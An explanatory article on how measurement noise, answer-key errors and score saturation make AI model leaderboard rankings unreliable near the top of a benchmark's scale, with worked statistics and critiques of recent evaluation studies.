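# How noise decides AI model rankings on saturated benchmarks

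## How benchmark scores become rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, that testers use to measure AI models. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug to fix. The tester gives the model every item and marks each answer by the scoring rule. On most benchmarks, an answer either passes or fails, and the model's score is the share of items it passed. A leaderboard is a table of models sorted by score, and a model's rank is its position in that table.

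In an invented example, a tester runs three models on a benchmark of 500 items. Model A passes 476, model B passes 475 and model C passes 474. The tester then runs them on a second benchmark of 500 items, where A passes 475, B passes 350 and C passes 225.

| Rank | Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 95.2% | 95% |
| 2 | B | 95.0% | 70% |
| 3 | C | 94.8% | 45% |

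Adjacent models are one item apart on the first benchmark and 125 items apart on the second, but the ranks are identical. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that scored higher, so it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. Someone who sees only "first, second, third" cannot tell which benchmark the ranks came from, even though C is nearly as good as A on the first and fails more than half the items on the second.

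That loss matters mostly because scores are measured with error. If scores were exact, a one-item lead would be small but real.

### The error in a score

Had the benchmark's makers written a different 500 questions of the same kind, model A would probably have passed 470 of them, or 481, rather than 476. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited measurement would give. For a pass-or-fail benchmark the simplest estimate of it is

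SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score written as a fraction and n is the number of items. The formula treats the benchmark as a series of coin tosses with a biased coin. Each item contributes a 1 or a 0, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent quantities of this kind divides the variance by n. The square root then turns the result back into the units of the score.

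For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), which is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. These errors roughly follow a bell curve, on which 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the middle. Multiplying 1.8 by 1.96 gives about 3.5 points, so the tester can report a score of 80% with a 95% confidence interval from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The "95%" describes the method used to build the interval. If testers drew many fresh sets of 500 questions, ran the model on each and built an interval the same way every time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true score. Nobody can tell from a single interval whether it is one of those that miss. Researchers can check the method's success rate in simulation, where the true value is known. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, simulates 1,000 fresh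 evaluations of a model on the same questions, with four attempts at each question, and counts how often the interval contains the true value.

On the first benchmark, a score of 95% on 500 items has a standard error of just under one point, or about five items. Neighbouring models differ by one item, about a fifth of that standard error. Model A's 95% confidence interval runs from 93.3% to 97.1%, and model C's from 92.9% to 96.7%. On the second benchmark, the standard errors are larger, around two points for B and C, but the gaps between models are 25 points, so noise is not a concern.

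Giving all three models the same questions generally makes the comparison more reliable, because a hard set lowers all their scores together, but it cannot help much here. Even if B failed exactly the 24 questions that A failed and then one more, that one question would be the only evidence that A is better.

A longer test also reduces the error, but slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of items only halves it. For a model scoring 95%, the benchmark would need nearly 12,000 items to bring the standard error down to 0.2 points, the size of the gap between A and B. Even then, the gap would be no bigger than the typical error in one score.

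The simple formula assumes that items are independent, and it breaks down at the top of the scale. A perfect score gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to pass every similar item. Statisticians have better interval methods for such cases, but the simple formula is usually enough to judge roughly whether a leaderboard gap is large compared with the noise.

A model's "true score" can mean how well it performs on the particular questions in a benchmark or how well it would perform across the wider universe of similar questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguished the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The simple standard error is appropriate for the wider universe. It is too large for the fixed set alone because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant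 when the questions are fixed. In comparing 22 leading models on three benchmarks, NIST noted that two models can differ reliably on the fixed set but not on the wider universe.

People mostly consult a coding benchmark because they have other code to write, so the relevant error is the larger one, which includes the uncertainty from the choice of test items. If A, B and C each give the same answers on every run, A's one-item lead over B on the first leaderboard is real for these 500 items, but it may not hold for other code.

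### Who acts on the order

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers and reported that all of them distrusted leaderboards but still used rankings as a rough aid in choosing models. The second claim looks overstated, because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand and, by the paper's own count, only three described them as a filter. Participants relied far more on recommendations from colleagues. But all three who work on language processing said that reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the top-ranked models, so rankings affect their work whether or not they trust them. Participants also asked for confidence intervals to tell which differences in rank were real.

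Buyers with less technical background seem more likely to be misled by rankings. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city selects language models. The interviewees could not connect a leaderboard score to their own use of a model. They also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model and pass over others that might do equally well in practice and better suit the city's other values. What people expect to do is weaker evidence than what they did, but this is the behaviour one would predict from readers who see an order and no margin of error. In response, Samson and colleagues replaced raw scores with ratings from 1 to 5 in the overview they built for the city. *MÖVE* (2026), which presents a benchmark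 for the German public sector, raises the same concern. It notes that leaderboards typically print ranks with no statement of uncertainty, so users cannot judge whether a difference is real, and it reports 95% intervals with its own scores.

The press has its own reason to prefer ranks, since a change at the top makes a headline. On November 10, 2026, the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique launched a weekly AI barometer. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* ("Google takes the lead, a single ranking is no longer enough"), announced that the world order in AI had shifted. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks into one figure, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. The barometer printed no margin of error for either score, but it did print margins for a second ranking, from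 Arena, a platform where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. There the Google model scored 1,526 ± 9 and the Anthropic model 1,505 ± 6. That 21-point gap is larger than the two margins combined, so it gave the headline some support, much more than did the one-point lead on the index, which the barometer singled out as its key measurement.

Arena is not strictly a benchmark, because it has no fixed set of items, but it produces the same kind of ranked table and developers follow it closely. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

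Betting markets go furthest in turning scores into rankings, because a contract on first place pays nothing for a close second. The exchange Kalshi lists a contract on which company's model will have the top coding average on the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A two-point lead may well be real, but the second decimal place is much less reliable, because by the simple formula, a standard error of 0.01 points at that level would require about 12 million items.

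A rival market, Polymarket, has a contract on first place in the Arena ranking at the end of 2026. If two models share a rank, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the win to the one with the higher score, using any unrounded digits behind the published table. If the scores still match exactly, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI. Only about $10,000 has been traded, among 89 people, but the rule is an explicit version of what happens in every sorted table, where one model is listed first even if there is little evidence that it is better.

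Governments both read and produce these tables. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, open for comment until March 31, 2026, lists buying and deploying AI among the decisions that such evaluations inform. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models itself. Its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST said the evaluation responded to an instruction in the US AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of China's leading models.

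In May 2026 CAISI published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its results table includes both situations from the invented example. On a set of 285 hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%. The standard errors are about three points, so the order of those two models is reliable. On a mathematics benchmark called PUMaC 2024, the four models in the table scored 96%, 96%, 95% and 93%. CAISI highlights the top performer on every benchmark, including PUMaC. But at scores around 96%, a benchmark needs nearly 400 items for a one-point gap to equal even one standard error, and a single year's mathematics contest is unlikely to have that many.

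CAISI based its conclusions on pooled results rather than on that row. It gave each model one capability estimate with a 95% interval. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, and the smaller OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. The intervals overlap, and CAISI described the two models as similar, though a leaderboard would have ranked one above the other.

On many benchmarks, the leading models now score close together near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. The models may still differ in their true mean scores, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) defines as each model's average over the whole population of tasks from which the benchmark's items came. Sorting models by these averages would give the true ranking, but a leaderboard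 sorts their measured scores. Each measured score is right on average, but sorting adds an error that no single model's standard error includes, because a model can reach the top through ability or luck and the leaderboard doesn't show which. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also finds that ranks within one benchmark can shift for several reasons.

Any of the six possible orders of models A, B and C could be the true one, but the leaderboard shows only one. When the true gaps between models are smaller than the measurement error, noise largely decides which order gets published.

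## What saturation is and why it hides real differences between models

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are nearly tied and score close to the ceiling. The ceiling is the highest score achievable in practice, which can be well below 100% if the benchmark has faulty items.

If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. When five models tie at 30% on a set of research problems, a better model still has room to score higher and break the tie. They cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as a benchmark where such a tie ended after a breakthrough in how developers built models. On a saturated benchmark, even a much better model has room to gain only a little.

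People also call a benchmark "saturated" when models have caught up with humans, but two models can both beat the human average and still be ten points apart. For many benchmarks, nobody has measured human performance consistently. Saturation also differs from contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Contamination can cause saturation by pushing scores up to the ceiling. But if only some of the models were trained on the questions, a contaminated benchmark may separate them clearly, and the ranking is then reliable but measures exposure to the test.

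### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the five best models on a benchmark's leaderboard and compute

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first-place and fifth-place scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

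They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from evaluation reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and each benchmark taken from those reports had to appear in at least five of them. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, language and origin. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

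Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age by itself had a weak effect. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age was a stronger predictor in a regression that included all the properties. The effect of test size is partly built into the measure, because more items give a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if scores stay the same. Citation counts added little once the analysis accounted for age. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

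Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between benchmarks with private test questions and those with public ones. On this basis, they reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster. That conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the 60 were saturated, so even if all four private ones had been unsaturated, that result would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The study could therefore hardly have detected a protective effect of any size.

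The index has a more serious problem. When Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error, they replace the number of items, n, with its square root. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and so look unsaturated. But a larger test does measure more precisely. Suppose the first and fifth models score 80.9% and 78% on a benchmark with 500 items. The square root of 500 is about 22, so the formula treats the benchmark as if it had 22 items. The standard error of the difference is then 12 points, R is 0.24 and the index is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With all 500 items, the standard error is 2.6 points, R is 1.14 and the index is 0.28, which is low.

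The paper gives details for five benchmarks, and the last two columns here repeat the calculation with the full n.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | under 0.001 |
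| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | under 0.001 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the choice of n changes the saturation label but not the conclusion about whether the models differ. The gap between first and fifth place is 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the test does not reliably separate the two models with either choice. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the choice of n changes both the label and the conclusion. The gap there is 2.9 standard errors, which is good evidence that the first model is better than the fifth, yet the published index puts the benchmark in the high-saturation group. Under that index, a 500-item benchmark on which the fifth model scores 78% stays in the high-saturation group until the leader is almost seven points ahead.

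Restoring the full n would not fix the index, because the cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 would then be far too strict. If five equally good models took the same test with independent errors, luck alone would put the best about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the worst on average. With the full n, that gap gives an index of 0.07, so the test would count as having low saturation even though the models are equally good. The square root roughly compensates for the strict cut-offs on small tests but overcompensates on large ones.

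Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their saturation index depends on its settings. They sorted the benchmarks into five groups, from very low to very high saturation, and counted how many stayed in the same group when they changed a setting. The share that stayed was 48% when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 23% when they ignored test size, and 18% when they used the full test size. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated was much steadier, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but poor for judging whether either one is saturated. That matters because they recommend that benchmark makers set criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark once its top models become indistinguishable.

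The formula doesn't test the second condition either. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the highest score so far, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, the benchmark behind Kalshi's betting contract, has the highest index in the table although its leaders scored only about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. The count of 29 therefore includes some stagnated benchmarks and at least one whose top models differ reliably, so it probably overstates how many were saturated in the full sense when the team collected the scores. However, those scores came from models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and stronger models have come out since.

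### Ceilings below 100%

Judging whether a benchmark is saturated or merely stagnated requires knowing its ceiling. The ceiling is usually unknown because it depends on how many of the benchmark's answer keys are wrong. If 3% of the keys in a 500-item benchmark are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on 15 questions and score 97%. A model that scores 99% must have matched at least ten of the wrong keys. On a multiple-choice test, it could have done so partly by luck, by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, or by having memorized the keys.

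Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that fits this description. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Their version of it gives the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key on an item as

P = c + (d − c) · σ( a(θ − b) )

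where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and c is the chance of matching the key by guessing. The last parameter, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. For a sound item it should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel ran 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item they fitted one curve with d fixed at 1 and another with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second fitted better, which happens when stronger models are more likely to disagree with the answer key. They flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. GPT-5.4, weighing the opinions of several strong models, judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest to be mislabelled or subjective. Those rates imply that 6% or 7% of all the items were mislabelled or subjective. The check is not fully independent,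 because both the flagging and the judging rely on strong models disagreeing with the key.

Land and Bikel then looked at which models agreed with the wrong keys. Six of the 114 were reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched these keys 78% of the time, while its peers matched them 38%. It also ranks high on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks, and part of its high score comes from agreeing with wrong keys. Land and Bikel suggest that test data may have leaked into its training set of 40 million examples, or that its makers tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The models' answers alone cannot show which happened.

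Researchers have known for some time that such mistakes are common. Land and Bikel cite MMLU-Redux, an earlier re-check of MMLU, which is a long-used multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The re-check found enough label errors to change the models' ranking.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks that most people considered finished. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers, removed bad questions and called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks". They found no bad questions in two of the three logic tests, but removed 86 of 250 questions from the reading test HotpotQA and 352 of 600 from the image test VQA v2.0. These counts are minimums, because the method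 misses any bad question on which every model matched the answer key.

Bad questions lower the ceiling less predictably than wrong keys do. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Vendrow and colleagues give an error rate of 5% in their introduction, but their table lists 26 bad questions out of 300, nearly 9%, plus one wrong answer that they corrected. The leading models of the time could still score about 95% on GSM8K because most of the faults were ambiguities or contradictions in the question, and a model can give the expected answer if it reads the question as its writer did. A perfect model is sure to fail only the one item with a wrong answer. Depending on how it reads the 26 others, it could score anywhere from 91% to 99.7% on this sample. That range is far wider than the gaps between models near the top, so nobody could tell from the scores alone how much room was left for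 improvement.

On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad labels, but real errors were hidden among them. After cleaning, none of the models tested got a perfect score on most of the sets. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted doing so because "it" got full of ink, and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models answered the pen instead of the coffee. These were models from January 2025, and today's may well do better, but the bad labels in the original benchmarks would make an improvement hard to detect.

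A benchmark's ceiling can also be much lower than people expect. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed to be struggling. Of 308 apparent failures, the reviewers attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

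The largest group of flawed questions came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions written by experts. The reviewers threw out 86 of the 202 physics questions. A model that answered every sound question correctly and failed every flawed one would have scored about 57%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 47%, about 10 points below that. On the 116 remaining questions, it scored 79%. This score is somewhat inflated, because the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they removed some of its failures but left in any flawed questions it had passed. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly and was marked wrong because the reference answer was wrong.

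On PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks, bad grading produced a ranking that had little to do with the models' ability in physics. All three models in this comparison answered without tools.

| Model | PHYBench score before review | PHYBench score after review |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

PHYBench was close to saturated before the review, but grading errors hid this by lowering scores and putting 20 points between the first and last of three models. After the review, the model in last place moved to first, and all three scored within three points of each other. With 87 questions left, the standard error of a score near 90% is about three points, so the corrected benchmark cannot rank these models.

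Image benchmarks also contain wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that are difficult to classify. When the scoring also accepted corrected labels, the best of 103 models rose from 42.5% to 53.0%. Some of that gain is automatic, because accepting extra answers can only raise a score. But among the five most accurate models, about a third of all errors fell on pictures that the audit's judges considered mislabelled. On a related benchmark, ImageNet-A, the judges missed almost all the labelling errors that a human annotator found. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks have similarly found tests that reject working code.

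### Why gaps shrink faster than noise

Even with perfect answer keys, a benchmark gets worse at separating models as they approach the top, because the gaps between their scores shrink faster than the standard error of each score. The standard error depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's score, so it is largest at 50% and falls towards zero at 100%. On a 500-item test, it is 2.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.4 points for one that scores 99%.

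To see why, one needs a measure of ability that has no upper limit. A common choice is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

x = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% is a logit of 0, 95% is 2.94 and 99% is 4.60, and the scale continues without end as the score approaches 100%. Solving for p gives the logistic curve, which is the S-shaped function σ in the item formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

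The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens out at both ends. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p). So if one model is better than another by a small amount of ability d, their scores differ by about

gap ≈ p(1 − p) · d

If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √( 2p(1 − p) / n ). Dividing the gap by this error gives

gap / error ≈ d · √( n · p(1 − p) / 2 )

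As accuracy p approaches 100%, the score gap produced by a fixed difference in ability shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). The gap therefore gets smaller relative to the error and becomes harder to detect.

Suppose two models take a 500-item test and the stronger one is ahead by 0.2 logits. The next table uses exact points on the curve, so its gaps differ slightly from the approximation.

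| Weaker model's true score | Stronger model's true score | Gap (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Chance that the weaker model comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.87 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.18 | 0.6 | 38% |

From the first row to the last, the error shrinks by a factor of five and the gap by a factor of 28. The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the chance of ranking the models in the wrong order rises from about one in 17 to more than one in three.

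The gap in failed questions also shrinks as scores rise. At the 50% level, the weaker model fails 250 questions on average and the stronger one 225. At 95%, they fail 25 and about 21. At 99%, they fail 5 and about 4, so the ranking depends on a handful of questions, and the 490 or so that both models pass don't affect it. Ranking the models as reliably at 95% as at 50% would take nearly 2,900 questions of the same kind. At 99%, it would take about 14,000.

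The percentages in the last column come from a bell curve, which treats scores as if they could take any value. This approximation is rough when models fail only four or five questions. If we count whole questions instead, the weaker of the two models at the 99% level scores higher about a third of the time, and the two tie about one time in eight. Splitting the ties equally between the models brings the weaker model's figure back to about 38%.

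Treating the two models' errors as independent is also a simplification. Both models take the same test, so the difference between their scores is somewhat more precise than the table shows. But the table also leaves out run-to-run noise in the models' answers and possible mistakes in the answer keys.

Wrong answer keys make the problem worse because they lower the score at which the curve flattens. Suppose again that 15 of the 500 keys are wrong, so the ceiling is 97%, and that every model fails those 15 items. A model that scores 95% then has 25 recorded failures, of which only 10 are real. A rival that is 0.2 logits better has about 8 real failures. The gap between their scores is 0.36 points, less than half what it would be if every key were correct, and the weaker model comes out ahead about 34% of the time instead of 26%.

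### Turning scores back into ability

The size of 0.2 logits is easier to judge with a scale that covers many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by assuming that every score follows the logistic curve:

score = σ( α(C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit could put all the models on a single scale, including pairs with no benchmark in common.

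One unit of capability is defined as one logit on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. So the 0.2-logit difference in the table was roughly the gap between the first and tenth models on WinoGrande, and neighbouring models were much closer. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units was a little over four months of progress.

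This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes and updates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version adds Bayesian modelling, which builds the uncertainty into the estimates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports that the index fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The study also notes that when a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different settings or providers, the index uses the highest. This favours models tested in more ways.

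In May 2026, Ihle and Bynke's *A benchmark is a sensor* used the index to show how much precision a benchmark loses near its ceiling. The paper compares a benchmark to a sensor that works well only within a limited range. Models too weak for any of the tasks all look alike, and so do models strong enough to find every task easy. The maker of a 1,000-question test can give all the questions a similar difficulty, which makes the test precise over a narrow range, or vary the difficulty, which makes it less precise over a wider range. In Epoch AI's terms, the first test has a steep curve and saturates quickly, while the second has a shallower curve and stays useful for longer.

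Their hypothetical example uses the private questions of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If a model scored 50%, its estimated place on the index would be 161.6 ± 0.75. If a later model scored 95%, its estimate would be 176 ± 4. The second range is eight points wide, two fifths of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The two estimates imply that one index point is worth about 0.2 logits on this benchmark, so the pair of models in the earlier table would be about one point apart, too close to distinguish with a margin of four points.

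That margin is too wide because it assumes that the error in the score is the same size everywhere, when scores actually vary less near the ceiling, as Ihle and Bynke themselves point out. *A benchmark is a sensor* divides the error in the score by the slope of the curve to get the error in ability. The slope is about five times smaller at 95% than at 50%, so the margin grows about fivefold, from 0.75 to 4. Those figures imply a constant scatter of nearly four points, which would regularly carry a model from 95% to 99%. If the scatter instead shrinks with the square root of p(1 − p), as it does for pass-or-fail items, the margin at 95% is about 1.7, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

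Combining many benchmarks helps because a model that scores near the maximum on one may be in the useful range of another. Ho and colleagues expect that two of OpenAI's models, o1 and o3, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. The index can separate them only because there are harder tests, on which o3 is clearly better. On very hard new benchmarks, most models score close to zero, where the curve is as flat as it is at the top. Ho and colleagues think this leads the method to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

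A single scale also leaves out real differences. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, though they acknowledge that this is false. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's models did better than expected from their overall capability. They did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's models did well on it. Two models with the same index value may therefore suit very different jobs.

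This whole argument assumes that 0.2 logits is the same amount of ability at 99% as at 50%, which the data don't establish. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 in IQ is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, and the spacing of the index likewise comes from modelling assumptions. Someone who measures ability in percentage points could therefore argue that a gap of 0.18 points really is small.

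For many purposes, though, the failure rate matters most, and comparing failure rates requires no theory of ability. In the last row of the earlier table, the weaker model fails 1% of the time and the stronger one 0.82%. A company that runs a million similar tasks would get about 10,000 failures from the first and 8,200 from the second. It would probably notice the difference, but a 500-item benchmark ranks the weaker model first about a third of the time.

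## Why the same model gets different scores

A tester who runs a model twice on the same benchmark rarely gets the same score, and two testers running the same model on it can differ by several points. Part of the difference is chance. The benchmark's makers could have picked other questions, and the model could have answered the same questions differently on another run. The rest comes from evaluation settings, which include everything the tester chooses, from the wording of the prompt to the computer the model works on. Collecting more data reduces chance errors but not the effect of a setting, because every run shares that setting.

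### Chance in the questions and chance in the answers

Models generate text with some randomness, so a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model passes item i. If the tester runs n items K times each and averages the results, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = Var(pᵢ) / n + E[ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ] / (nK)

The first term is question-sampling noise, the error from the choice of items. Var(pᵢ) measures how much the chance of passing varies from item to item. The second term is run-to-run noise, where pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of each attempt at item i and E is the average over all items. K appears only in the second term, so extra runs reduce only run-to-run noise, while extra items reduce both.

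With a single run, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average of the pᵢ. (Var(pᵢ) equals E[pᵢ²] − p², and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p − E[pᵢ²], so the E[pᵢ²] terms cancel.) This is the square of the simple standard error, so the simple formula covers both kinds of noise for one run but doesn't show how much there is of each.

Two hypothetical benchmarks of 500 items show how much the benefit of repeated runs can vary. On the first, a model always passes 400 items and always fails the other 100. On the second, it has an 80% chance of passing each item. On both, it averages 80%, and the standard error for one run is 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 0.6 points on the second benchmark but leaves it at 1.8 on the first, where every run gives the same results.

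Real benchmarks lie in between. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They gave each problem to 16 models five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected each of the 15,840 programs. Two models had run under inconsistent settings, so the summary figures cover the other 14.

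For each model they computed 1 + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/Var(pᵢ), the variance of a score from one run divided by the variance that would remain after unlimited runs. They call this ratio a "variance ceiling", which is unrelated to the ceiling of a benchmark. The median ratio was 1.34. Because the standard error is the square root of the variance, even unlimited runs would make the median model's confidence intervals only 14% narrower. Across models, the reduction ranged from 2% to 23%. More runs would help so little because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model got the same verdict on all five runs for 80% of the problems.

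Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest ratio, scored 81%. Based on the published variances, its standard error is 3.9 points after one run, 3.2 after five and 3.0 after infinitely many. Running it once on twice as many problems would reduce the error to 2.8. However, new problems cost more than new runs because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run.

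These figures hold for one benchmark at one temperature. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 that is common in work on repeated attempts. Their per-model results suggest that repetition helps more when scores are high. All three models that scored above 80% had ratios above 1.5, and only one of the other eleven did.

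Errors also vary between runs when scores are much higher. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave leading models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and collected five answers to each. GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong on its first run, and a majority vote over the five runs corrected 18 of them. For the five models that scored above 97%, the vote corrected nearly half of the first-run errors, so about half of their errors on a given run were on questions they usually get right. These counts don't support Ku's conclusion that the models' few errors are deterministic, even though all five answers were the same on 89% to 95% of the questions, depending on the model.

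### Runs of the same agent

Run-to-run noise can build up more when a model works as an agent, because it takes dozens of steps with software tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent) at two temperatures, ten times per combination. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Most published results on agent benchmarks come from one run.

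One model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The simple formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points at that level, so run-to-run noise made up about a quarter of the variance, the same share as for the median model on LeetCode. For DeepSWE-preview on the other scaffold, the share was about half. That model solved 34% of the bugs on an average run, but it solved 53% at least once in five attempts and only 16% on all five, so it fixed 37% of the bugs on some runs but not others.

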